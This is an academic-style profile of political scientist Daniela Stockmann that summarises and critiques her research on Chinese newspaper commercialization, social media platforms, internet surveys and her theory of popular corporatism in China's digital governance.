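# Daniela Stockmann: from research on Chinese media to digital governance at the Hertie School

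## Training, Leiden and the first book on Chinese media (to 2015)

Daniela Stockmann, also known as Danie Stockmann, is a political scientist who studies the politics of media and digital technology in China and Europe. The Hertie School, a public policy school in Berlin, lists her as Professor of Digital Governance and director of its Centre for Digital Governance (*Prof. Daniela Stockmann, PhD*). Digital governance means the rules, norms and decisions by which states, companies and citizens shape how digital technology develops and is used. Stockmann taught political science at Leiden University in the Netherlands before moving to Berlin in 2017. She became known for her book about newspapers, *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* (2013).

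Stockmann holds degrees from Rochester in New York State, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, and Michigan, according to *Danie Stockmann*, a speaker's biography from the Berlin digital conference re:publica. IPIE's *Prof. Daniela Stockmann* lists the London degree as an MA in Chinese Studies (2001) and the Michigan degree as a PhD in political science (2007). In her early research, which had the working title *Propaganda for Sale*, she asked how commercial pressure changes what Chinese newspapers print and what their readers think. She published an answer in the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad in March 2008, under a headline about Chinese media moving from censorship to self-censorship.

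Sources give different ranks for her at Leiden. Leiden University's *Danie Stockmann*, a staff page from the academic year 2014/15, lists her as "senior lecturer"; a notice on Digital Podcast for an interview of December 2014 gives "assistant professor"; later biographies give "associate professor". Dutch universities translate *universitair hoofddocent*, the rank below full professor, as both "senior lecturer" and "associate professor", so those two titles probably describe the same post. The podcast notice may have been out of date.

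### Newspapers between the market and the party

In 1979 China had 69 newspapers, and the party and government ran all of them. The political scientist Susan Shirk (2011) writes in *Changing Media, Changing China* that the state wanted to spend less on the press, so it let papers sell advertising from 1979 and keep the profits from 1983. She adds that in 2003 the party ended compulsory subscriptions to official papers and stopped subsidies to all but a few papers in each province. Researchers use the term "media commercialization" for this shift from state funding to dependence on advertising and audiences. By 2012 the country had 1,938 newspapers and 9,884 periodicals, figures that Caixin's *Book Review* (2013) took from the first chapter of Stockmann's book.

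The party stopped paying for the media but kept control of them. In *Who Believes Propaganda?*, Stockmann (2010) explains that outside investors could hold no more than 49 per cent of a media outlet and that every major newspaper had to register under a state or party organization. The Propaganda Department, the party body that supervises the press, could influence appointments and issue instructions on content. The editor of the *Global Times*, a popular foreign affairs paper, told Shirk that he knew he would lose his job if he strayed too far from his superiors' line.

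There were good reasons to think this arrangement would not last. A newspaper that depends on its readers has a motive to print what they want to know, including things officials would rather keep quiet. News also helps people act together. Shirk explains that protesting alone is enormously risky, but people who know that thousands of others have read the same story can expect others to join them. She cites comparative research in which press freedom and civil liberties significantly lowered an authoritarian regime's odds of survival. Party conservatives had partly blamed looser press controls for the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

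But livelier media could also help the leadership learn what the public wanted and which local officials were misbehaving, in a country without competitive elections to supply that information. Political scientists use the term responsive authoritarianism for non-democratic rule that allows limited public voice in order to learn what people think. Stockmann used the term in the title of a 2015 book chapter on Chinese media.

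### How commercial papers help the party

Stockmann (2013) argues in *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* that media markets make one-party regimes more stable. Her reasoning starts with credibility, and she explains the mechanism in detail in her 2010 article from the same book project.

Readers trust a source if they think it knows the facts and reports them fairly. Stockmann interviewed 46 editors and journalists in Beijing and Chongqing, who sorted newspapers into three types. Official papers, such as the *People's Daily*, had a government or party sponsor and relied on advertising and indirect subsidy. Commercialized papers relied entirely on advertising and investment and aimed to make a profit. Semi-official papers, often evening papers, fell in between and took no outside investment. The journalists regarded official papers as experts on the government's position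 and non-official papers as experts on ordinary people's lives. They also thought that official papers printed propaganda, a word that is fairly neutral in Chinese, and that the others printed "real news", including bad news. Of the Beijing residents asked which paper gave them a feeling of trust, 83 per cent picked a non-official one.

The papers earned some of this trust. On ordinary days journalists could report as they liked within broad limits, and the commercial papers pushed at those limits. They called this "hitting edge balls", after the table tennis shot that clips the edge of the table and is almost impossible to return. They published stories before an instruction could arrive, or ignored one that had already come.

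On a sensitive issue, however, the Propaganda Department could call editors to a meeting and make coverage uniform within a day. This is the most important step in the argument, because readers who have learned over months that a tabloid is on the side of ordinary people still trust it when it starts to carry the government's message. They would be sceptical of the same words in the *People's Daily*.

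This works only if the state can enforce its restrictions. If it can't, or chooses not to, the same credibility makes commercial papers better at spreading anger. Stockmann therefore argues that the effect of media markets depends on the institutional design of the state, and the book compares China with authoritarian regimes in the Middle East, North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and the former Soviet Union to examine this. A ruling party with influence in every newsroom can allow media markets to develop and still restrain them. By this reasoning, a dictator without such an organization can't control the newspapers that readers have come to trust.

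### The evidence

For the book, Stockmann drew on interviews with journalists and propaganda officials, more than 2,000 newspaper articles, experiments and opinion surveys. Part of this research concerns competition between newspapers. Her 2011 article *Race to the Bottom* used computer-aided text analysis to compare the tone of news about the United States in the *People's Daily* and the *Beijing Evening News* in 1999 and 2003, before and after the rise of commercialized papers in Beijing. The results suggest that new competitors can push less commercial papers to change their content too, in this case towards more negative news about the United States, so market pressure does not necessarily make coverage more liberal.

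In *Remote Control*, Stockmann and Mary Gallagher (2011) criticized the tendency to explain the durability of authoritarian regimes mainly through elections, and looked at the media and the courts instead. They had already written together in 2007 about the use of mass media to mobilize people for legal reform.

The most revealing test came about by accident, because a survey of Beijing residents by a Peking University research centre, due to finish in 2004, was still under way in spring 2005. On 5 April Japan's education ministry approved school history textbooks that many Chinese people thought whitewashed Japanese war crimes. On 9 April, after a peaceful march, several hundred protesters tried to storm the Japanese ambassador's residence in Beijing. The press had covered Japan freely until then, but the Propaganda Department immediately told papers not to report the marches and to stay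 close to the government line.

The survey ran from mid-March to mid-May and included 385 people interviewed before the change and 232 interviewed after it, with a response rate of 56.1 per cent. Stockmann treated the earlier group as a control group and the later one as people exposed to press restrictions. The later group was slightly younger, richer, better educated and more male, and she adjusted for such differences.

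She first checked that the news coverage had changed. She took 89 articles about the textbooks from the *People's Daily* and the *Beijing Youth Daily*, a non-official paper, and counted the positive and negative words near any term for Japan. After 9 April, articles in both papers were on average about eight words less negative, and the gap between the papers shrank. An editor-in-chief had explained that gap to her in the first week of April, saying, "Commercialization means that they respond more to the demands of the reader."

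She then looked at the readers, scoring each one's usual papers from fully official to fully commercialized. Respondents had rated their feelings towards Japan on a "thermometer", where a higher number means warmer feelings. The figures below, derived from her regression, show how many degrees warmer or colder each kind of reader felt than readers of official papers did before 9 April.

| Usual papers | Before 9 April | After 9 April | Change |
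|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Commercialized | −14.3 | −17.6 | −3.3 |

Everyone grew colder towards Japan after the protests, but readers of commercialized papers did so much less. Stockmann infers that the softer coverage reached and calmed them, while readers of official papers discounted what they read. A further analysis supports this interpretation. Among readers of commercialized papers, heavier readers were more hostile to Japan than lighter readers before the restrictions and less hostile afterwards.

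The article's conclusion seems to rely too heavily on this result. The key estimate, that commercialized papers softened the change by 6.3 degrees, has a standard error of 10.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. Stockmann acknowledges that the estimate is not statistically significant and attributes this to the small number of people interviewed after 9 April. She also reports a similar pattern when she compares internet users with newspaper readers.

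A second difficulty, reported in a footnote, is that people with the most negative views of Japan tended to stop reading newspapers after 9 April. Stockmann holds that this did not affect her results, because she left non-readers out of the analysis. But leaving them out could produce the pattern she found. Readers of commercialized papers were more hostile to begin with, and if the angriest of them stopped reading, the remaining readers would look calmer even if no article had changed anyone's mind. The protests and the restrictions also began at almost the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

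Her findings on which papers people chose are firmer. In her chapter for Shirk's collection, Stockmann used the 2005 survey to study where people looked for news in a crisis. They used the official press to learn the government's position, and commercial media and the internet for news they could believe. During the protests they became more likely to abandon official sources. In the 2010 article's estimates, the drop in the use of official papers after 9 April is statistically clear. Readers drifted back to those papers a few weeks later, when two Taiwanese party leaders visited the mainland, because they wanted to know what the government was doing. Stockmann's work therefore provides good evidence that Beijing residents trusted and sought out commercial papers, but only suggestive evidence that those papers changed their minds.

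Feelings about Japan are also only indirect evidence of a regime's stability. In 2005 the public wanted the government to be tougher on a foreign country. A crisis in which the public blamed the party itself would be a harder test.

### Reception and prize

Dan Chen, in the review *Daniela Stockmann, Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* (2014), published in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, called the book "an excellent example of mixed methods and interdisciplinary research". Francis Lee, in *Pacific Affairs*, judged it a significant contribution to work on relations between media and state in China. Both verdicts come from extracts that the publisher chose, so they would be expected to be favourable.

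*The realities of authoritarian media in China*, Philip Cass's 2016 review for *Pacific Journalism Review*, opens more bluntly, describing China as an authoritarian state with a taste for capitalism whose methods of media control have not changed since Mao's time. On that view, commercialization would matter rather little. Cass has a point about the methods, since the party still appoints editors and issues orders. But under Mao there was no commercial press whose reputation the party could use, and Stockmann set out to explain this newer part of the system.

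Xiao Qiang, the editor of the website *China Digital Times*, offers a challenge from the other direction in Shirk's collection. He argues that the party can no longer keep absolute control of information and that power in Chinese society is shifting as a result. The case of Sun Zhigang gives this view some support. Sun, a young graduate, died in detention in Guangdong in 2003. A commercial newspaper broke the story, news websites spread it, and within about two months the government had abolished the practice of detaining migrants who lacked a special identity card.

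Stockmann's theory can accommodate the case, because a government that learns of a grievance and fixes it may come out stronger. But the theory could then accommodate any outcome, with obedient and critical papers both counted as supporting the regime. The condition about enforcement prevents this. If the Propaganda Department ordered silence on a major issue and commercial papers kept publishing, the theory would predict trouble for the party. Xiao and Stockmann disagree, in effect, about how often that will happen, and the internet made the question more pressing than it had been for newspapers.

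The book won the 2015 Goldsmith Book Prize in the academic category (Goldsmith Awards, *2015 Winner, Goldsmith Book Prize*). The Shorenstein Center at the Harvard Kennedy School awards the prize for work on media, politics and public policy. At the ceremony on 3 March 2015, Thomas Patterson, a Harvard professor of government and the press, speaking for the jury, called the findings "counter-intuitive" (Leiden University, *Daniela Stockmann awarded Goldsmith Book Prize*, 2015). By then Stockmann had a European Research Council grant to study social media, where the party faced millions of people who could publish without an editor.

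## The European grant and the survey of Chinese internet users (2014 to 2020)

The newspaper readers in Stockmann's early research could choose a paper but could rarely respond to it in public. Social media changed that. To study the effects of this change, Stockmann received a Starting Grant (no. 338478) from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of academic research. The project, "Authoritarianism 2.0: The Internet, Political Discussion, and Authoritarian Rule in China", received about 1.5 million euros, according to the Hertie School. GSI's *Authoritarianism2.0* (2014), a library record of the grant, lists the project as running from 1 March 2014 to 31 August 2019.

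In her proposal, which the EU research database CORDIS reproduces, Stockmann suggested that people's impressions of an online discussion can affect them independently of its content. Someone who sees a variety of opinions and some open disagreement may become more willing to speak up or take action. Her four objectives were to find out who takes part and how active participants differ from passive ones, to compare the technical settings of online discussion, to measure how much diversity and disagreement each group perceives, and to learn whether people act on those perceptions. She paid unusual attention to passive participants because they outnumber active ones.

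The Hertie School (2017) announced in March 2017 that Stockmann was joining from Leiden as Professor of Digital Politics and Media and bringing the project with her. According to CORDIS's *Authoritarianism2.0*, the school's share of the grant was €534,765, a little over a third, and Leiden remained the other beneficiary. Ting Luo, a postdoctoral researcher on the project at Leiden, also moved to the Hertie School and became Stockmann's main co-author.

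### A square, a living room and a workshop

The team began by interviewing 20 academics and product managers between January and May 2015, including staff at the technology companies Tencent, Sina and Baidu. Stockmann and Luo (2017) explain in *Which Social Media Facilitate Online Public Opinion in China?* that asking about "interactivity" allowed them to discuss politics with managers in an apolitical way. The managers said that, for commercial reasons, each social media platform concentrates on one need of its users and designs its features around that need.

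Sina's Weibo, which began as a copy of Twitter, lets anyone become a source of information. Posts are public unless the user restricts them, and forwarded posts include earlier comments. Tencent's WeChat helps people keep up with friends, family and acquaintances. It combines messaging, including group chats, with Moments, a page where users post to their contacts. Baidu Tieba hosts forums for people with a shared interest, who can reply beneath one another's comments. One interviewee compared Weibo to a square where everyone can speak and WeChat to a living room for invited guests, and Stockmann and Luo compared Tieba to a workshop.

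They also interviewed 92 users in two rounds, ending in March 2016. One woman had cautiously expressed her positive views of homosexuality on Moments through a film about two women in love, knowing that relatives and colleagues would see the post. A few contacts liked it or complimented her new profile picture, but nobody discussed the subject. Stockmann and Luo drew on such accounts to develop the idea that political issues take shape in WeChat chats and Tieba forums, then reach a wider public through Weibo.

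### Does design change political talk?

Interviews could suggest this but not measure it. In *Designing Authoritarian Deliberation*, Stockmann, Luo and Shen (2019) tested the effect of design in two ways. The first used a national face-to-face survey that a Chinese university research centre conducted from May to July 2014. They scored, from 0 to 6, how often people discussed "current affairs or political news" online. Chinese respondents take this phrase to mean permitted topics, such as health care reform. Interviewers also asked whether people had ever criticized officials or policy, or discussed protest, online.

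Weibo users discussed the permitted topics between "occasionally" and "sometimes", while WeChat users almost never did. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for interest in politics, the size of people's online networks and other characteristics. On sensitive topics, however, Weibo users were no more likely than others to have discussed protest, and were less likely to have criticized officials.

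People who enjoy political argument may prefer Weibo, so the researchers added an experiment. In May and June 2016 they surveyed 1,489 members of an online panel, of whom 1,192 used both platforms. They randomly assigned these 1,192 people to see a popular picture joking about Beijing's smog either in a Weibo layout or on WeChat Moments. Those who saw it on Weibo were 17 per cent more likely to say they would forward it with a comment, a difference significant only at the lenient 0.1 level. They were also 21 per cent more likely to say they would send it to another platform and 31 per cent more likely to say they would discuss the issue with friends.

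The experiment tested only Moments, so it is weaker evidence about WeChat as a whole. In the 2014 survey, WeChat users who joined group chats talked about politics roughly as much as internet users who did not use WeChat. Moments, where one person addresses everybody they know, seems to be the part of WeChat that discourages political talk.

The largest effect was on talking to friends, online or offline, which is also odd because a more convenient forwarding button doesn't make offline conversations easier. Participants may have responded partly to Weibo's reputation as a place for opinions. Stockmann and colleagues checked for some such associations and found that the two groups did not differ in how they compared the platforms' censorship or political content. That helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the buttons and menus from the effect of everything else people know about Weibo.

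### Rules for "PRC users"

The researchers attribute the lack of an effect on sensitive topics to limits the state imposes on all platforms. Companies write some of these limits into their contracts with users. *Who is a PRC User?* (Stockmann, Garten and Luo, 2020) compares the terms of service and privacy policies of WeChat and Weibo in 2014 and 2019, using WhatsApp and Twitter as benchmarks.

Both Chinese companies had separate terms for users from the People's Republic of China (PRC). WeChat applied them to anyone using the service in China, to Chinese citizens anywhere in the world and to companies incorporated in China. PRC users had to accept bans on damaging the national reputation, undermining national unity and spreading rumours, which the international terms did not contain. By 2019 WeChat's privacy policy also allowed Tencent to analyse personal data without consent for reasons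 such as the national interest.

Stockmann and colleagues call the companies "remarkably transparent" about content management and argue that clear rules teach users to censor themselves. But users learn little from a ban on "rumours" when officials decide what counts as one. The contracts also disclose only what the companies may delete, not what they actually delete.

The researchers also conclude that American platforms had moved towards the Chinese approach, because by 2019 Twitter and WhatsApp distinguished between regions. The resemblance is limited, since anyone could read all the American versions and none contained China's political prohibitions. The researchers caution that four companies at two points in time can't establish a general trend.

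### Finding people without a household list

The project's own national survey, the China Internet Survey (CIS 2018), ran from July to September 2018. Its main technical problem was migration. China registers households at an official place of residence, and many people who move from the countryside to a city remain unregistered there, so a sample drawn from the city's list will miss them. Stockmann and Luo (2025) explain in *The Digital Dilemma*, the opening chapter of their later book, that they sampled places by satellite coordinates (GPS) instead.

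The team first drew 75 townships, giving populous ones a higher chance of selection. They divided each township into cells a little under a kilometre across and picked two, one from the most densely populated fifth and one from the rest. Within each cell they listed one-hectare squares in random order. Field supervisors located the centre of the first square, approached the five nearest households and continued down the list until they had 20 respondents. Anyone aged 18 to 65 who lived there was eligible, with or without local registration.

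Of 4,686 eligible households, 3,144 gave an interview, a response rate of 67.1 per cent. The sample left out Tibet and Xinjiang. A separate survey in Beijing reached 2,522 people, with a response rate of 50 per cent.

Foreign researchers need a Chinese partner and official permission for fieldwork in China, and the team twice had to reduce the number of sensitive questions. They used paper questionnaires because local officials scrolled slowly through tablets, which gave them more time to find something worrying. To learn who got around the national firewall, interviewers asked people which websites they had visited from a list that included blocked ones, rather than asking directly. Stockmann and Luo (2025) report in *Citizens and Social Media Platforms* that about 12 per cent of internet users crossed the firewall for political information.

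### A different picture from the official one

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a body under the country's internet regulator, is a major source of figures for researchers and journalists. Stockmann and Luo searched a citation index and found that about a fifth of academic articles on the Chinese internet cite its reports. In *The China Quarterly* in 2025, they compared CNNIC's figures with their own and warned in the abstract that differences in method can lead to "vastly different conclusions".

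| Measure, 2018 | CNNIC | CIS 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Population online | 56% | 71% |
| Gap between urban and rural areas | 37 points | 7 points |
| Internet users on WeChat | 83% (Moments only) | 99% |
| Internet users on QQ, Tencent's older messenger | 59% (its Qzone pages only) | 64% |
| Internet users on Weibo | 42% | 21% |

Stockmann and Luo conclude that official statistics underestimate internet use by roughly 15 percentage points. They attribute this to CNNIC's telephone interviews, which miss people who go online without a phone of their own. But by their own estimate such people make up 4 per cent of internet users, or about 3 per cent of the population, which is too few to explain the gap. A more likely cause is the difference in age range. CNNIC counts everyone aged six and over, while the CIS 2018 stops at 65. A survey of working-age adults should find a higher rate of internet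 use even if both surveys are accurate.

Their case on the rural gap is better. Chinese local governments sometimes obtain urban status for thinly populated towns to attract construction. Stockmann and Luo counted such towns as rural, and they acknowledge that much of the difference comes from this choice. The choice is sensible for finding out whether remote places are online. CNNIC also withholds its sample size and response rate, so outsiders can't properly check its estimates.

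If only a fifth of internet users were on Weibo, the platform that most encourages political talk reached a fairly small audience. The survey also casts some doubt on the smog experiment, because only 3 per cent of internet users said they took part in online surveys or similar paid work, and they were younger, richer and better educated than other users. The researchers had weighted their 2016 panel to resemble internet users in general, but weighting can't correct for every difference between such participants and other users.

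Repeating the CIS 2018 would settle some of these questions, but this is unlikely to happen soon because China tightened its rules on exporting data in 2021 and Chinese scholars have grown wary of foreign partners.

### What readers see and what they do

The project compared users who post or comment on politics, whom Stockmann calls "discussants", with those who only read, whom she calls "lurkers". Her team reported in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* that discussants use social media mainly for social purposes and lurkers mainly for information. Lurkers also tend to see the discussion as more diverse and more enthusiastic than discussants do.

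People who perceived more diversity and enthusiasm were more likely to respond to a local problem by complaining to the media or a social organization, or by boycotting a company's products. They were also more likely to attend a public hearing or an educational campaign when local government invited them to take part. The team found no link between these perceptions and joining protests.

This is a milder kind of mobilization than "Authoritarianism 2.0" might suggest, and much of it suits a government that wants to hear complaints without facing protests. But Stockmann gives no effect sizes in the summary, and the influence could run the other way, since people who already go to public hearings may read more widely and so notice more opinions. People also have good reason not to mention protest to an interviewer at their door, so the missing link to protest may partly reflect what they were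 willing to admit.

### Do people tell interviewers the truth?

That suspicion applies to every survey under authoritarian rule, and Stockmann and Luo offer three replies. The first is that they began with long interviews, in which people are more likely to trust the researcher, and used them to write and test the survey questions. This should have improved the questions, but it can't show how many of the 3,144 respondents answered honestly.

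Their second reply is that Chinese respondents give biased answers to only some political questions, and that fear does not seem to be the reason. An earlier study by another researcher found that worried people tend to skip a question rather than lie, and few respondents in the CIS 2018 skipped questions. But Stockmann and Luo claim only that the evidence on fear holds for the years before Xi Jinping came to power, and their survey dates from 2018. A low rate of skipping may also mean that the questions had become mild enough to answer safely.

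A list experiment would have provided a more direct check. Respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which, so nobody can identify a sensitive answer. The team dropped the idea because the format confused people in trials. An earlier list experiment, which Stockmann and colleagues cite, found no sign that Chinese respondents hid criticism of political leaders. This finding supports the survey answers about criticism, but not those on other subjects.

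The third reply is that frightened people would play down their political talk, but respondents reported plenty of it. Hertie School's *Online political talk in China*, which announces a lecture by the two authors, describes Chinese internet users as "surprisingly active". This shows that people will admit to discussing politics. However, the 2019 study had relied on "current affairs" sounding harmless in Chinese, and respondents can safely claim an interest in harmless topics while concealing their opinions about the party.

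In *Online Political Discussion Under Authoritarianism*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) used the same survey to examine how citizens perceive discussion that they know the state censors. People generally saw more diversity online than offline. Those concerned about political repercussions reported more diversity online than others did, and those concerned about social approval reported more both online and offline. Only people worried about exposing personal information saw online discussion as more uniform.

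Fear might explain this pattern if nervous respondents told interviewers that online debate is diverse in order to flatter the government. They would then have answered the question dishonestly, whereas the second reply depends on worried people having either skipped it or answered honestly.

Respondents may also have answered sincerely, since people who read a lot of daring posts would notice both the range of opinion and the risk of expressing it. This would fit the finding about lurkers. It would also explain why fear went with higher ratings for online discussion in particular, since someone giving flattering answers might be expected to praise offline discussion too. The measure of fear is indirect as well. Interviewers asked why "other people" might be careful when discussing politics, so a respondent could describe a danger without feeling threatened.

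The 2025 finding therefore weakens the second reply without refuting it. The result for social approval is at least as troubling, because people who care about others' opinions gave the agreeable answer in both settings. These findings cast little doubt on simple facts such as who uses WeChat, which few people have reason to hide. Answers about perceived diversity are far more open to this kind of bias. In their book, Stockmann and Luo connect perceived diversity with trust in the central government, and earlier researchers have found biased answers about that trust in China too. If the same cautious people inflate both answers, the two will be correlated even when neither affects the other.

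## Governing Digital China and the theory of popular corporatism (2025 to 2026)

In *Governing Digital China* (Cambridge University Press), Stockmann and Luo (2025) make the link between perceived diversity and political trust part of a larger argument about how China governs its internet. They combine their surveys with interviews and government purchasing records.

Stockmann and Luo start from a problem that every government faces, which they call the digital dilemma. Digital businesses need people who are free to experiment and connect, but people who can connect easily can also organize against the government. Shutting down the internet may stop a protest, but a long shutdown damages the economy. Speaking to Kuo (2026) in *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo*, Stockmann credited the term to Phil Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute and his co-authors.

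Stockmann and Luo think the usual account of digital governance in China, in which the state commands and platform firms obey, overestimates what the state can do. Officials can tell a company to delete a post, but they lack the skills to build an app that hundreds of millions of people will choose to use. Luo told Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, that governments don't know how to run a technology company.

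### State, firms and users

Their alternative is popular corporatism, a model in which the state, platform firms and citizens influence one another and the state leads. Luo compared it to a car with the government at the wheel and companies and citizens as passengers who give feedback on the driving.

The state can coerce firms or reward them with subsidies, contracts and access to markets. But it also needs their help, so it hires them. A firm acts as a "consultant" when it supplies expertise and data, and as an "insider" when it takes over a government task for payment. Stockmann gave Hendrix the example of officials who want to publicize the party's accomplishments in Fujian province. They ask Sina or Tencent how to do this online, and the company's staff shape the campaign by advising them.

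A platform's business depends on the data its users produce. Discussants write political content, and even lurkers leave a record of what they read. When censorship or loss of privacy exceeds what users will tolerate, large groups of them post less or go elsewhere. A company can ignore one person's departure but not a fall in activity across a target group, so it has a commercial reason to resist some official demands. In *Popular Corporatism*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) argue that the data also give the company the bargaining power to resist.

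Stockmann and Luo published an earlier version of the model in *Xi Jinping's Partnership with Technology Companies and Social Media Platforms* (2024). They argued that even Xi Jinping depends on companies' information and organization, and called the arrangement a "corporate management model". *Governing Digital China* gives users a much larger part. This matters for the book's originality, because Rogier Creemers of Leiden University had already described a growing "symbiosis" between private internet companies and the political sphere in *Disrupting the Chinese state*. The claim that ordinary users have some power in this relationship is newer, but the evidence for it is weaker.

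### What officials buy from platforms

The best evidence that the state depends on firms comes from procurement notices, in which government bodies announce what they are buying and from whom. In *The Role of Companies in Social Media Governance*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) use these notices to show that officials regarded Tencent and Sina as the only companies able to provide key services for managing online opinion. Other notices show that the state relies on Alibaba for cloud computing and for software that includes artificial intelligence.

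Such notices record the officials' own reasons, which outsiders rarely see. However, an official who wants to avoid competitive bidding has an incentive to declare that only one company is suitable. The notices also can't show that a supplier can refuse an order.

Platforms with more insider access tend to experience less censorship, according to Nguyen's *Governing Digital China*, a report on Stockmann and Luo's book talk for Duke Kunshan University in November 2025. Stockmann and Luo interpret this as a concession won by the firms. It could equally be a reward for obedience, since officials have less need to interfere with a company that already polices itself well.

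*Governing Digital China* describes social media under Hu Jintao as loose command and control, and dates the rise of popular corporatism to the end of Hu's leadership and the years under his successor, Xi Jinping. This timing is surprising because Xi tightened censorship. The two trends are compatible if tighter control requires more monitoring, because the state must then buy more from the few firms that can provide it. But in that case a firm can gain influence without its users gaining freedom.

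Platforms have more freedom than the newspapers in Stockmann's first book because a private company can run a platform without a state or party sponsor. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* links this difference to the platforms' greater discretion over content.

### How strong is the users' bottom line?

Luo said at the book talk that most Chinese users value privacy and that they respond to stricter controls, such as compulsory real-name registration, by using a platform less or switching to another. Stockmann told Hendrix that a "very, very significant percentage" of those surveyed took steps to protect their privacy.

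Since only about 12 per cent of users cross the national firewall for political information, a Chinese platform competes mainly with other Chinese platforms. Stockmann mentions video-streaming services and smaller sites with lighter moderation as alternatives. But nearly all internet users are on WeChat, and leaving it would cut them off from their contacts. They can discuss politics elsewhere and still use WeChat for everything else, which threatens Tencent much less than losing them altogether would.

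Stockmann and Luo also find that privacy concerns matter less than people's other motives for using social media. The bottom line, the point at which users leave, may therefore be quite low. The theory would be easier to test if Stockmann and Luo specified in advance how much censorship or data collection users will tolerate. Currently, researchers can identify the bottom line only after users have started to leave.

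### Sesame Credit

Alibaba's Sesame Credit, a credit score for users of the payment app Alipay, shows how the theory's parts are supposed to fit together. Stockmann and Luo treat it as part of the social credit system (SCS), China's collection of government blacklists, local rating schemes and commercial credit scores. The system is far less orderly than its reputation abroad suggests. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* describes thousands of governing documents, large regional differences and no clear definition of "credit".

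Commercial scores addressed a gap in the banking system. Luo explained to Hendrix that many people paid in cash and had no credit history, and that banks did not share data. Alibaba could use online payment records to judge who was likely to repay a loan. It developed a financial credit rating in 2008, six years before the central government announced its plan for the SCS.

Stockmann and Luo conclude that technology companies did much to inspire China's social credit system. But the State Council, the country's cabinet, had already issued guidance on building such a system in 2007, so Alibaba probably contributed the method of scoring individuals by their transactions rather than the idea of social credit itself.

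After the 2014 plan, the central bank authorized eight companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to run pilots, according to TechNode's *China's Social Credit System* (2017). In 2017 the bank refused to license any of them as a credit rating system. The Dutch website ChinaTalk reports that the bank thought Sesame Credit collected too much data and had a conflict of interest, probably because people could raise their scores by shopping with Alibaba and paying with Alipay.

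Alibaba and Tencent resisted the state's requests to share their data centrally, and Stockmann and Luo find that the state treated them more leniently than other firms. The central bank withheld the licence, but both companies kept running their scores and controlling their data. Taylor (2023) agrees in *From Alipay to the Digital Yuan* that neither company's scoring system contributes user data directly to the national social credit system.

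Taylor's point supports the claim of resistance, but it also helps critics who say that commercial scores are not part of the social credit system. Stockmann and Luo reply that the scores connect the system's economic and political sides, and that they dominate what Chinese citizens know about it. This is a good reason to study Sesame Credit to learn how people experience social credit, but it doesn't justify applying the results to court blacklists, which can punish people who never chose to take part.

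The case also raises doubts about whether fear of losing users explains Alibaba's refusal to share data. Stockmann describes Alibaba as having "almost a monopoly" in this field, with Tencent as its one major competitor, which would leave users few alternatives. A simpler explanation is that the data were valuable and a central database could have helped competitors. Stockmann and Luo do note that large platforms resist sharing data with competitors as well as with the state, but users' preferences may have had little to do with Alibaba's refusal.

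People used commercial credit ratings mainly for the financial benefits, such as easier access to loans, which outweighed concerns about privacy. Stockmann and Luo matched the locations of their survey respondents with county-level data on Alibaba's financial services. In the communities most integrated into those services, people were almost certain to use the ratings. Less developed provinces led in adoption.

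People who experienced credit rating as mainly financial thought it less likely that anyone would use their data for political purposes, and were more supportive of state involvement in the SCS. Respondents in general preferred state involvement to company involvement. Alibaba's convenient service thus seems to have increased goodwill toward the government.

That goodwill depends on a belief that could prove wrong, because Stockmann and Luo warn that the state can reuse financial data for political purposes. The regional comparison is also open to other explanations. People in poorer provinces may trust the central government for reasons unrelated to Alipay, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences the researchers measured.

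### Does openness create trust?

The book's broadest claim about citizens is that partial openness helps the regime. Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *Implications for Political Trust*, report that people who saw political discussion on WeChat as less controlled and more diverse expressed more trust in the central government. The pattern held on other platforms and when the level of censorship changed. They used two national surveys, the CIS 2018 and a similar 2008 survey with 3,989 respondents and a 72 per cent response rate.

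The data support their claim that this relationship is positive, but can't establish that the experience of openness ends up "boosting support for the regime", as they go on to write. Trust may come first, since someone who trusts the government is less likely to write posts that censors delete and may interpret a missing post more charitably. A preference for harmless topics could also produce both answers, and cautious respondents may exaggerate both.

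Stockmann and Luo answer that careful process tracing, which reconstructs events step by step, strengthens their causal claims. It can do this for claims about government and company decisions, such as those in the dispute over credit data, but it can't show whether a particular WeChat user first noticed an open discussion and then came to trust Beijing. To show that, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly, or randomly show some of them a more open discussion and then measure their trust.

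The surveys measure how open people think the discussion is. A government could improve that impression by allowing more criticism or by hiding its censorship better. Even a proven causal effect would therefore not establish Stockmann and Luo's conclusion that political stability requires "at least partial liberalization", because the evidence is just as consistent with a state that only needs to look partly liberal.

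### Rival accounts and the crackdown on Alibaba

The early public response to *Governing Digital China* seems to have come mainly through interviews, talks and endorsements. The publisher's page carries praise from Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, Yuhua Wang of Harvard and Phil Howard, whose term the authors borrowed. Endorsements are advertising, so other research on the same questions is a better test of the book.

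Shazeda Ahmed's Berkeley dissertation, *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, describes how three large companies, in financial technology, ride-hailing and food delivery, negotiated over how the state could use their data. For example, they gave officials aggregate figures on passengers' unpaid debts or built narrow channels for monitoring food safety. These findings are independent evidence against a simple version of some scholars' view that the relationship is outsourcing, in which the state uses media and technology companies as instruments.

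Ahmed also found that companies resisted orders from government bodies they thought lacked sufficient authority. This suggests that a large platform may be able to defy a minor agency but not the national leadership. She adds that hundreds of smaller firms won contracts to build local databases and scoring platforms, so the largest companies were not essential to every task.

Ahmed's conclusion about citizens conflicts with the "popular" half of the theory, because in her account the state defines what citizens need without asking them. Stockmann and Luo could respond that users don't have to be asked, because companies learn their preferences from what they do online. But those preferences influence the government only when a company finds it profitable to pass them on.

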